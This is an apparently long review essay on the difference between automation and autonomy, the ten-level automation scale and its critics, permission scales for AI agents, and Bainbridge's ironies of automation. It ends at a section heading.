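# Automation and autonomy in AI systems: the difference, why it is missed, and what human-autonomy teaming research has found

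## What automation, autonomy and human-autonomy teaming mean

Automation is a machine's performance of a function that a person would otherwise perform, in a way the machine's designers specified. Autonomy is how far a machine chooses its own actions in situations that nobody specified in advance, and how far people permit it to act on those choices. Psychologists and engineers have written about automation since at least the 1950s. Human-autonomy teaming, the study of people working alongside machines that have some autonomy, is a newer field. These machines include drones, robots and AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and uses software tools to act towards a goal someone gave it.

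A very capable automated machine can look much like an autonomous one. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use the example of a pilot to distinguish them. The pilot's life depends on an advanced autopilot that makes complicated stability decisions in difficult conditions, yet relying on it causes the pilot no anxiety. The pilot sets a heading and an altitude much as someone picks a floor in an elevator. But the same pilot would probably recoil if an autonomous drone were to replace a trusted wingman (the pilot of the accompanying aircraft) on a dangerous mission.

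This example is an illustration, not a survey of pilots, but it shows how the two machines differ. The autopilot does one fixed job, and the pilot can easily check that it is doing it. With the drone, the pilot has no comparable way to check and has to give up control in the belief that it will help when needed. This raises serious questions that don't come up with an autopilot, such as whether the drone recognises the same threats as the pilot and whether the two can communicate fast enough as things change. Sophistication can't explain the difference, since both machines make hard decisions on which the pilot's life depends.

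### Automation

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) traces how the definition of automation has changed. A 1956 definition was the replacement of man by machine, or the use of machines to control other machines. By 1980, reviewers were complaining that every definition depended on the system its author had in mind. A 1991 definition of automation as a process that controls a function or task without human intervention then became widely accepted.

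The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, defines automation as any device or system that partly or fully performs a function a human operator used to carry out. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, uses nearly the same wording. As a result, what counts as automation changes over time. A car's electric starter motor counted while drivers still remembered the hand crank, but now it is just part of the car. Automatic elevators no longer count either, though cruise control and autopilots still do.

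These definitions don't cover what happens when circumstances fall outside the designers' plan. Lyons and colleagues consider this critical, because automation works within the limits of its programming and is unusable beyond them. It may have some flexibility within those limits. Adaptive automation, for instance, monitors a person's state, such as physiological signs of overload, and steps in when a reading crosses a threshold. This is still automation, even though the system can look as if it is deciding for itself, because a designer or operator chose the variable, the threshold and the response.

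### Autonomy

The word "autonomy" combines the Greek for "self" and "law", as *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* explains. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines autonomous systems as those that can respond to situations their designers did not program or anticipate, and that have a degree of self-government. The working definition above is similar but makes the element of permission explicit.

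Some definitions of autonomy don't require a system to handle unforeseen situations. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a 2026 interview study, uses one in which a robot's autonomy is the extent to which it runs its own operations without external control. A washing machine in mid-cycle would count as quite autonomous by that definition but not by the National Academies' definition, because its makers programmed the whole cycle. Researchers disagree about which kind of definition to use, and the choice makes a good deal of difference to what counts as evidence.

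Autonomy can be split into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control while it acts. A drone that can fly a whole search pattern unaided but has to wait for an operator to approve each turn is highly self-sufficient but barely self-directed. A robot vacuum that roams the house without anyone steering it, but keeps getting stuck under the sofa and needing rescue, is highly self-directed but not very self-sufficient. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (2022) defines self-directedness more strictly, requiring that the agent can choose its own goals. It also describes an older view of autonomy as a relation, in which a machine that depends on someone for one task may be autonomous from them for another.

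Authority is distinct from autonomy. The National Research Council used the term in 1997 to mean the power to carry out functions that the operator cannot override. On the Airbus A320, software keeps the aircraft inside a safe range of manoeuvres, and the crew can exceed that range only by switching off certain flight control computers. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777, the corresponding limits are soft, so the crew can push through them. The Airbus system therefore has a great deal of authority but very little autonomy in the working sense, because it enforces limits that engineers fixed beforehand.

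How humanlike a machine seems does not show how autonomous it is. Lyons and colleagues mention Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, which draws strong social responses from people but has almost no autonomy. A warehouse cart that picks its own goals and plans where to put the stock may be highly autonomous, yet people feel no bond with it.

These researchers call the difference between the autopilot and the wingman qualitative and real, but they also write that the distinction between automation and autonomy lies "in the eye of the human beholder", since all machines run on deterministic algorithms. These statements are consistent if the real difference is in how people behave towards the machine. People can treat a machine as a tool when they can predict it exactly, but if they can't see what determines its actions, they start to reason about its goals and abilities, as they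 would with a colleague.

### Teams and shared autonomy

A human-autonomy team consists of people and at least one autonomous agent working interdependently towards a shared goal, each with its own role. Interdependence means that each party's work depends on the other's or could benefit from it. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed recent research for an agreed definition and found none. The only elaborate definition it found came from O'Neill and colleagues and has five elements: the machine has a high degree of agency, it communicates, it conveys what it intends to do, it and the people develop a shared mental model (a compatible understanding of the job and of one another), and the two sides depend on each other. The National Academies define a "human-AI team" more broadly, as one or more people and one or more AI systems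 that need to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task, whether or not the AI has any autonomy.

Most accounts of teams distinguish taskwork, which is doing one's own part of the job, from teamwork, which is coordinating that part with everyone else's. An autopilot does only taskwork. A good wingman also has to keep the other pilots informed, however well he or she flies. Teamwork depends on situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

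Shared autonomy is a tighter arrangement, in which a person and a machine jointly determine the same action, usually with the machine inferring the person's goal. For example, when someone pushes a joystick roughly towards a cup, the robot arm works out which cup they want and corrects the path. Some researchers use the term more loosely, for a division of labour. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) uses it for the middle of three settings for controlling robots in a kitchen. At the lowest setting, the user directs the robot's movement with an eye tracker and triggers each action through electrodes that read brain signals. In the middle setting, the user still picks the objects and gives the high-level commands, but the robot drives itself to a landmark when the user looks at it. At the highest, the user selects a food or drink and the robot does the rest.

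### The ten-level scale

Those three settings are a small example of levels of automation, a term for any ordered scale from full human control to full machine control. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. A teleoperator is a machine with its own sensors and motors that a person operates remotely. At the time, nobody could build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the sea bed by itself, so the practical question was how much of the work to give to a computer while a person supervised.

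The wording has changed a little over the years. The table paraphrases the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which is now more or less standard.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Chooses among them |
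| 3 | Cuts the options to a short list | Chooses from the list |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Takes the recommendation or leaves it |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a short delay | Can veto it before time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Learns what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Can ask what happened |
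| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Learns what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

At levels 2 to 4, the person chooses the action and may carry it out by hand or let the machine do it. The person's role changes most between levels 4 and 7. At level 5 the person consents to the action, at level 6 they have a chance to object, and at level 7 they only find out about it. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's power to act stays the same and only the reporting changes.

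In 1998, the National Research Council thought the scale best suited to one kind of function, selecting decisions and actions. It also described the levels as qualitative and relative, and did not intend them even as a strict ordinal measure, although its own table labels one end "high" and the other "low". Similar later scales, including the levels of driving automation that carmakers use, have reached a far larger audience.

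### Four stages, and a phone map

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is meant to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can then set a separate level of automation for each stage.

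Air traffic control illustrates the four stages fairly clearly. In the first, acquiring information, radar finds the aircraft, and software may highlight the ones that matter and grey out the others. In the second, analysing that information, a computer uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to calculate how long they have until they meet. In the third, choosing an action, a person or a computer picks an instruction that will keep them apart. In the fourth, carrying out the action, the controller gives the pilot the instruction by voice or presses a key to send it over a data link. The National Research Council's 1998 scheme had only three stages and counted the calculation of time to contact as part of acquiring information. The model of 2000 made analysis a separate stage.

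A walking map on a phone is a good everyday example. In *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019) built four versions of one and assigned levels to its features. A blue dot that showed the walker's position at all times was level 10. A dot that appeared for ten seconds when the walker pressed a "GPS on" button was level 8. Notes about landmarks that popped up automatically, with a buzz, were level 9, and notes that walkers typed in themselves were level 1.

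A map app has no single level of automation, because the level can differ at each stage of the task. The dot and the pop-up notes belong to the stages of acquiring and analysing information. At the stage of choosing a route, an ordinary map app is at level 3 if it offers three routes and level 4 if it offers just one. Recalculating after a wrong turn and then announcing the new route is at level 7. Carrying out the action is at level 1 in every case, since the person does all the walking.

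Assigning levels takes some judgement. Brügger and colleagues chose level 10 for the dot, but level 7 would also be reasonable, because a dot that is always visible is always informing the walker. Even at level 10, the dot has no autonomy in the working sense, because it shows a position as its designers specified and never has to choose anything in a situation they didn't foresee. The scale describes who decides and who acts, not whether anyone anticipated the situation, although the standard wording of the top level does use the word "autonomously".

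### What underestimating autonomy can mean

People who warn that designers or users underestimate autonomy may have quite different mistakes in mind.

One mistake is to overlook that a machine may act in ways nobody specified. For example, a squadron that treated a drone wingman as a second autopilot would write procedures only for the behaviours on the manufacturer's list and would be unprepared for any others.

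Another mistake is to overlook the coordination that an autonomous machine requires from the people around it. The squadron might fully expect surprises from the drone and still count it as one pilot saved. That count covers the taskwork but omits the teamwork, which is the effort of telling the drone what the others plan to do, finding out its planned actions, and noticing when the two no longer match.

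People can also underuse a machine because they underestimate what it can do or how much freedom it can safely have. For example, the pilot may insist on approving every move even though the drone can scout ahead on its own.

These three mistakes don't have to occur together, and correcting one can make another worse. A pilot who has learned to expect surprises from the drone has a reason to restrict it tightly, and so to leave more of its capability unused. Evidence of one mistake is therefore not necessarily evidence of the others. For example, a record of which features people leave switched off is evidence about unused capability, but we can learn very little from it about whether those people would be ready for unplanned behaviour.

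People also make the opposite error, overestimating a machine, and researchers have many terms for this error and its effects. The National Academies' glossary includes brittleness, in which automation fails at the edges of the conditions its designers had in mind, often without warning. It also includes the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while all goes well, but people come to depend on it more and may then do worse when it fails. A single event can involve both overestimation and underestimation, so any piece of evidence needs to be checked for both. If an operator watches a machine do something strange and doesn't step in, the operator may not have realised that the machine was free to do it, which underestimates its autonomy, or may have assumed that the machine had a good reason, which overestimates its competence. An observer can't tell these mistakes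 apart, and the operator may well have made both.

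## The theoretical dispute over whether autonomy is a higher level of automation

Many designers and standards put autonomy at the top of a scale of automation, so that a machine becomes autonomous once people have handed over enough of the work. Some researchers object that autonomy has at least two dimensions, which one scale can't measure. Others object that it is a different kind of thing from automation. Some researchers disagree with both groups and see a single continuum, and at least one finds the word "autonomous" a distraction. A stricter school would reserve the word "autonomous" for people.

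### Two dimensions

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) starts from everyday uses of the word “autonomy”, which cover both self-sufficiency and self-directedness. French speakers use *autonome* in the first sense for a person who can live independently, and an autonomous region is self-directed because outsiders don't control it.

They plot the two on a square, with self-sufficiency along the bottom and self-directedness up the side. A machine in the bottom left corner is a burden, because it can do little and needs direction even for that. In the bottom right is a capable machine that people give little freedom, which they call under-reliance. In the top left is a machine with more freedom than its abilities justify, which they call over-trust. A machine in the top right is both capable and free, but the people around it may not understand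 what it is doing. David Woods, one of the four authors, uses the term "strong silent automation" for such machines, which give no sign of what they are doing, why, or when they will finish.

Bradshaw and colleagues use the early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. NASA worried about the high cost of a failure, so a large team of engineers micromanaged the rovers and left some of their ability to act alone unused. This caution may have been justified, since nobody can repair a rover on Mars. Bradshaw and colleagues don't estimate how often the rovers would have failed with more freedom, so it's hard to say how much reliance would have been right.

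On this view, a designer should raise a machine's capability and freedom together. A defender of levels could reply that if designers always keep the two matched, a single scale can describe both. That is true, but the machines that cause trouble are mostly those whose capability and freedom don't match, and a single number describes them badly.

Two dimensions may also be too few. Self-sufficiency depends on the situation, as Bradshaw and colleagues themselves point out. A thermostat is highly self-sufficient in a house but would be useless outdoors in Antarctica. A Navy SEAL depends on the rest of the team for much of the job, despite seeming highly autonomous.

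### A difference in kind

According to Lyons and colleagues, an autonomous machine differs from an automated one in that it generalises from what it has learned and has some authority to direct its own actions towards a goal.

If that is right, moving up the ten-level scale never produces autonomy. Like the blue dot on the phone map, a car's airbag is already at level 10, because it fires without consulting the driver. More latitude would make the airbag faster or subtler, but would not enable it to handle a situation its engineers never considered.

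Lyons and colleagues also claim that people cooperate differently with an autonomous machine, and they cite an experiment in which a path planner recommended rerouting a drone. Participants complied twice as often when they could see the reason for the recommendation. This supports the point about explanations, but it doesn't show that the planner was autonomous. A planner that followed fixed rules would puzzle an operator just as much if the operator couldn't see the rules.

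A researcher can think autonomy is different in kind from automation and still find levels of automation useful. David Kaber, an industrial engineer, published a framework in 2018 that separates autonomous agents from automated ones. His 2019 paper, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, still advised designers to start with levels of automation when first working out what people and machines could each do in a new system.

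One objection is that learning and generalising come in degrees. A speech recogniser copes with voices it has never heard, yet few people would call it autonomous. Nobody has said how much generalising is enough, and Lyons and colleagues concede that the line depends on the observer. The distinction can still be real if its boundary is vague. Even if autonomy shades gradually into automation, the ten levels don't measure how a machine behaves in situations outside its design, so they are the wrong scale for identifying autonomy.

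### One continuum, or a word that adds nothing

Mica Endsley, known for her work on situation awareness, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Her *Situation awareness and the future of automation* presents a design model in which the level of autonomy runs from fully manual, through various kinds of help with carrying out and deciding on actions, to supervisory control and full automation. Besides the level, designers have to choose which function to automate and when.

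The best argument for treating autonomy as a higher level of automation is that operators have the same problems with more capable machines. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over. This also applies to systems that learn, which may well make the problem worse. A 2015 US Air Force report on autonomy lists difficulties already familiar from research on automation, including lower situation awareness, extra workload from added complexity, and decision aids that slow people down without making them more accurate.

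A new word can also lead people to overlook existing research. Gawron complains that as aviation research moved from automation to autonomy, people forgot a whole generation of earlier work. A designer who believes that autonomy is entirely new has less reason to read forty years of autopilot studies.

In *Enough Fluff* (2022), William Kaliardos, an FAA engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues that automating a function means implementing it in hardware and software, and that each function is either automated or not. In his view, automation appears to come in degrees when someone divides a function into smaller ones and gives some of them to a person. He thinks "autonomous" is a relative and subjective word that distracts engineers from saying what the machine is for.

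He tests whether the newer vocabulary adds anything by taking four recommendations from the National Academies' report on human-AI teaming and blanking out the word "AI". The recommendations are that people need to understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its help and control it in good time. The word "automation" fits every blank equally well. The one exception he allows is that a system built by machine learning may be unable to explain its output.

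This works well when someone can write the function down. A regulator can define and test "hold this altitude." "Deal with whatever comes up" is also a function, in a way, but we learn almost nothing from hearing that a machine has automated it. Kaliardos would probably answer that no regulator should approve anything so vague, which is a reasonable rule in aviation. But the rule doesn't help much with an AI agent that has a web browser and a code editor, because people already use such agents and nobody can list in advance everything they might do.

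Endsley and Kaliardos both see continuity between automation and autonomy, but they disagree about whether levels of automation are useful. Endsley keeps levels as one part of a larger model, while Kaliardos thinks they hide the detail that engineers need. Whether autonomy differs in kind from automation is therefore a separate question from whether levels are useful.

### Only accountable people are autonomous

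The strictest position comes from moral philosophy. Immanuel Kant distinguished autonomy, in which people act on a law they give themselves, from heteronomy, in which the law comes from outside them. By that standard every machine is heteronomous, however capable it is, because its purposes come from its makers and owners.

Autonomy in this sense includes a right to make mistakes. Patients and hospitals grant a surgeon that right because she understands what is at stake and has to answer for what she does, but a surgical robot can't answer for anything. People who call a machine autonomous may lose track of who is responsible and give up authority they ought to keep. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports one of the criticisms Kaber has collected, that levels of automation don't identify who is responsible for the outcome.

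Bradshaw and colleagues accept part of this. They write that only people can bear responsibility for consequences, and only people decide how to delegate authority to machines. *Although Autonomous Cars Are Not Yet Manufactured, Their Acceptance Already Is* makes a milder version of the complaint, objecting that "autonomous car" is a misnomer and that loose terms have raised the expectations of governments and the public too far. This worry about overestimating machines is in tension with the worry that people underestimate them.

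One reply is that a machine might some day qualify as autonomous. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White takes up the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's challenge to give an account of artificial moral agents that are rational and free, as Kant requires, and also perfectly ethical, as their builders would like. These demands seem to conflict, since an agent free to choose is presumably free to choose badly. White calls the challenge "seemingly impossible", a phrase that does not rule such agents out.

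A more useful reply to the Kantian argument is that engineers who use the word "autonomy" aren't usually making a moral claim. *Governance of artificial agency and AI value chains* (Casanovas and Noriega, 2026) treats legal autonomy, moral agency, delegated agency and liability as separate but connected concepts. With this distinction, one can deny that a drone is a moral agent and still ask how far it chooses its own actions. A machine can, after all, behave in ways that surprise people even if it can't be held responsible for what it does. The Kantian argument is a good reason for designers to name a responsible person for every machine, but they can't use it to decide how much freedom the machine should have.

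### The Pentagon and its roadmaps

By 2012, the branches of the US military had spent a good deal of time and money defining autonomy and drawing up roadmaps that used levels of autonomy as milestones. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, urged them to stop. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), gives two reasons.

The first reason is that the planners had misread the levels. Sheridan meant his scale to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment. The planners took it to mean that a vehicle operates at one level, that the levels are discrete, and that each is harder to build than the one below. The second reason is that real missions consist of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can have its own division of work between person and computer, which may change during the mission.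 A drone, like the phone map, can therefore be at a high level for one function and a low level for another.

The task force thought that this mistake had practical consequences. A programme that aims for the next level will concentrate on machine functions and neglect the displays and tools that let operators check whether the machine is still doing what the mission needs. The resulting system is brittle, and the military has to add staff to fill the gaps. The task force also thought that levels increased commanders' fears of machines with no limits, because a scale that ends in full autonomy suggests that every programme is heading there.

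It proposed replacing levels with three considerations. Designers should ask which users a function serves, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. They should also be open about the trade-offs they make. For example, a system that gives the best possible results on expected missions may adapt poorly to unexpected ones, and a system that follows its plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer makes sense.

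The Board calls autonomy a continuum and does not see it as different in kind from automation. It counts any capability that someone delegates to a machine as autonomous, and holds that designers determine how independent an unmanned vehicle can be. It objects to using levels to plan development.

The Board also reported that the military was underusing autonomy, citing automated take-off and landing, navigation between waypoints, automatic return to base after a lost signal, and path planning. These functions do what their designers specified, so they are automation by the working definition. The finding is therefore evidence only of unused capability.

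The case against roadmaps rests on the judgement of experts who reviewed military programmes, without a comparison of projects that did and didn't use levels. Poor design, hurried deployment and inadequate training, which the Board also blames, could have caused many of the same failures. Three years after the Board gave its advice, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) set out the Pentagon's research plans using the Board's definition and three-part framework. The Board published another study of autonomy in 2016. According to Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, the Board had been instructed to find out what stood in the way of greater use.

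### Seven objections to levels

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their article partly in response to the Board, so the two sources shouldn't count as independent support for each other. Bradshaw and colleagues give seven further reasons to distrust levels. Some apply only when a whole system gets one level, and others apply to any scale.

Bradshaw and colleagues' complaint that levels lump together different kinds of work applies mostly when a whole system is given a single level. Giving each stage its own level, as in the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, largely accounts for the differences between reasoning, deciding and acting. When the FAA approves aircraft, it similarly separates control automation, such as an autopilot, from information automation, such as a fuel calculation, because the two need different criteria. But Bradshaw and colleagues also distinguish taskwork from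 teamwork, and none of the four stages covers coordination.

They also object that levels don't form a consistent order, since a machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness. This is a strong objection to any scale that mixes the two, but it doesn't apply to a scale that measures only one of them.

The levels of driving automation show how much a single scale can leave out. Kaliardos counts three basic driving functions: controlling speed, steering, and noticing and reacting to events. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode, each may involve judging whether conditions are suitable, and each can be split into deciding and acting. That gives 24 items (3 × 2 × 2 × 2), any of which could fall to the driver or the car, but the carmakers' standard has only six levels. Level 1 covers steering or speed control and level 2 covers both, so moving from one to the other adds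 a function without changing the relationship between car and driver. Kaliardos accepts that the scale may be adequate for describing cars in general terms. He is more worried that a US advisory committee on drones appeared to recommend tying pilots' qualifications to similarly coarse levels.

A broader objection is that autonomy depends on context, so even a level assigned to a single function may be right on a clear day and wrong in fog. Designers can assign a separate level for each situation, but then they have a great many levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, see a problem with this. Levels were supposed to let designers predict how people would perform with a new system. If every function in every situation needs its own level, the levels only describe individual cases and offer no general prediction. Whether levels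 predict performance at all is an empirical question.

Jamieson and Skraaning quote an FAA working group which found that several airlines had based policies on a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. The airlines later changed these policies because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that don't form a hierarchy.

Another of the seven reasons is that levels encourage people to oversimplify, for example by treating simultaneous work as a sequence. This claim is about how people think and could apply to any scale. It may apply even more to the four-stage model than to the ten levels, since the stages have a natural order but a busy controller often carries out all of them at once.

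The remaining objections are that levels are insufficient for problems of teamwork, that they aren't centred on people, and that they give software developers too little guidance. These apply to every scale, but they show only that levels aren't enough. Endsley and Kaber would both accept that, since they recommend using levels alongside other methods. The second objection is probably the weakest. Hardly any design concept guarantees by itself that technology will be usable, useful, understandable and observable, yet Bradshaw and colleagues argue that if levels were human-centred, nobody would have to add these requirements.

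The point about guidance has some support from practice. Jamieson describes a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling at which a software architect asked whether anyone had found levels of automation useful, and nobody had. This was only one workshop, but the people there were trying to build such automation. He and Skraaning also found that research into levels did not help them answer questions about highly automated nuclear plants, such as whether operators should deal with many small automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one member of the crew or everyone should communicate with it.

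### The substitution myth

The substitution myth is the belief that a machine can take over a task from a person and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Levels of automation make this easy to believe because each step up the ten-level scale moves a duty from the person to the computer, as though the amount of work stayed the same and only who did it changed.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that help of any kind changes the task. Writing an essay on a computer instead of with a pencil is faster in some ways, but it requires different skills and is impossible in a power cut. A household robot may do a chore by itself, but its owner has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it. In more complicated workplaces, the new mental work often comes at the worst moments, and people may lack the context to do it well because the machine has been handling things without them.

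Savings also tend to disappear because organisations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace, which Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems. Bradshaw and colleagues cite as a warning a US Navy programme that began from the belief that more autonomous machines would let large ships sail with smaller crews. In their view, the engineers who built such machines usually gave too little thought to how people and machines would depend on each other.

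Kaliardos similarly argues that automation moves human error elsewhere, often to places where it does more harm, rather than removing it from flying as people often claim. He adds that this claim ignores the accidents that pilots quietly prevent. He gives autonomy no special status, so the substitution myth can arise from ordinary automation and doesn't depend on any theory of autonomy.

Replacing people with machines is not always a mistake. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement can make sense in some factory jobs. They also describe software that NASA designed to run distant spacecraft without people, because radio signals from Earth would arrive too late to deal with an urgent problem. The myth is the assumption that replacing people will change nothing else. A manager who expects new work and plans for it may still benefit considerably from automation.

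### What one number hides

Suppose three drones inspect a gas pipeline, where they can meet ten kinds of surprise, such as fog, a fallen tree or another aircraft. Drones A and B run the same software, which can handle nine of the ten. B is allowed to act on nine of the ten without asking its operator, while A is allowed to act on only one and has to ask about the rest. Drone C has the same permissions as B, but its older software can handle only one.

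| Drone | Surprises it can handle | Surprises it may act on without asking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 5 |

A and B have the same capability but different permissions. On the ten-level scale, A mostly works at level 5, where the person has to consent, and B at level 7, where the computer acts and then reports. Anyone who reads the levels as a measure of sophistication will think B is more advanced. A's owner might then buy better software for it, although it only needs different permissions.

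Drones B and C are both at level 7 because they have the same permissions, but C is less capable and is allowed to act on at least eight kinds of surprise that it can't handle. Scoring the drones on capability instead would separate B from C, but it would give A and B the same score, even though A's operator spends the day approving decisions that the drone could have made itself.

Averaging the two columns is worse, because A and C then both score 5. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, A is a case of under-reliance and C of over-trust, which need opposite remedies. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe the same mismatch in robot swarms. They call a swarm's capability its level of automation and its freedom its level of autonomy. If the freedom exceeds the capability, people rely on the swarm too much, and if the freedom is less than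 the capability, they leave some of that capability unused.

Even two numbers don't show whether a system can handle the surprises it is allowed to act on. B can handle nine surprises and is allowed to act on nine, but they may not be the same nine. The one it can't handle might be another aircraft, and the operator may have let B act on that even though the totals match.

A single scale could lead to each of the three kinds of underestimation. The simplest is to overlook unplanned behaviour. One level 7 drone may pick from a list of responses while another makes up new ones, but a safety officer who knows only their level would write the same procedures for both. People could also overlook coordination, because the higher levels seem to leave them less to do. A manager may then cut staff, acting on the substitution myth.

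Capping the level of automation for a whole machine could lead to underuse. Suppose a regulator doesn't trust drone B near other aircraft and limits it to level 5. B must then also ask permission to fly around a fallen tree. With a separate rule for each function, the regulator could have restricted how B flies near other aircraft without restricting how it avoids obstacles like the tree.

The same number could also make people overestimate a machine, as when someone takes C's level 7 for a sign of skill. A careful designer could use levels without making any of these mistakes. A scale might mislead people in these ways, but finding out how often it does requires evidence from real designers and operators.

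### Scales of permission

If the trouble comes from mixing capability with freedom, one solution is to measure only freedom. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a scale for this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as a decision developers make, separate from what the agent can do. Each of the five levels gives the user a different role. To show that capability needn't change between levels, they imagine an agent that uses the same model and tools at every level to help produce a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

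| Level | The user's role | How the research report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share out the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or needs a decision signed off |
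| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or press an emergency off-switch |

This extends the comparison between drones A and B to five steps. It avoids the objection about inconsistent order fairly well, because each step reduces the user's control. It also focuses on people more clearly than the ten-level scale does, since it describes what they do and how they communicate with the agent.

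Feng and colleagues' scale, however, does not measure autonomy in this report's working sense, which requires a system to choose what to do in situations nobody foresaw. They give a high autonomy rating to an agent that can only use a calculator but runs constantly in the background without supervision. That agent never has to make such a choice, so it is better described as unsupervised automation.

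The proposed test for an agent's level also depends on capability. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as level 5. If not, the tester increases the help until it does, and the amount of help decides the level. An incompetent agent will therefore get a low level, but so will a capable agent that stops to wait for an approval that never comes. The test gives these two very different agents the same result, much as the average did for drones A and C.

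Their proposal for certificates handles this better. An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and setting. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate. Permission would then always come with a statement of the capability and context that justify it, which is roughly what Bradshaw and colleagues asked for.

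*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as authority that depends on the task, the setting and how the team has agreed to work, so the same AI agent can have more of it in one situation than in another. The paper divides authority into four parts: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller tasks, starting new tasks, and changing how the team works.

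Then they rank the results in five levels, which brings back some of the old difficulty. Four kinds of authority, each of which an agent either has or lacks, allow 16 combinations. The five levels use only four of these, because the lowest two grant no authority and differ only in whether the agent may make suggestions. For example, an agent that monitors a company's software might be allowed to start a task when it finds a fault, but not to carry out the fix. This sensible arrangement fits none of the levels, so a team choosing from them might never think of it.

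A scale of permission therefore avoids some of the objections, provided that it covers one kind of authority, for one task, in one setting. It can't show whether a machine should have the freedom it has, so people need a separate measure of capability. It also provides little information about teamwork. Feng and colleagues describe how an agent and its user might communicate at each level, but two agents at level 4 could differ greatly in how well they explain the actions that need approval.

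An agent's permission in practice can also differ from what its design specifies. Feng and colleagues worry that users at level 4 will lose interest and approve whatever the agent asks. An agent whose user approves every request unread is designed for level 4 but behaves almost exactly as it would at level 5. The design documents would not show this, so someone has to check what the user reads and how often the user refuses.

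## Controlled experiments on levels of automation

Psychologists were studying the problem of people approving automated requests without reading them decades before AI agents existed. In the usual experiment, people do the same task at several levels of automation, and then the automation stops working or makes a mistake. If levels are a good guide for designers, the level should help predict how well people cope.

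### The ironies of automation

The idea behind most of these experiments comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to do without them. But designers also make mistakes, and they leave operators with the tasks they couldn't automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

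Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be close to a beginner again, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and people gain it mainly by controlling the plant. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from manual work, which the next generation would never acquire.

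Operators who take over also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to react to an alarm within seconds doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is also difficult because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, it's hard to see how a person could check those decisions as they happen.

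People who only monitor a machine lose the awareness and skill they would need to take over from it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge suggests remedies such as a short period of manual control in every shift, and machines that fail obviously instead of masking a growing fault. She also points out that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. Her paper draws on earlier studies and on experience in industrial plants, and doesn't measure how much worse the problem gets as automation increases.

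### An expert system that fails

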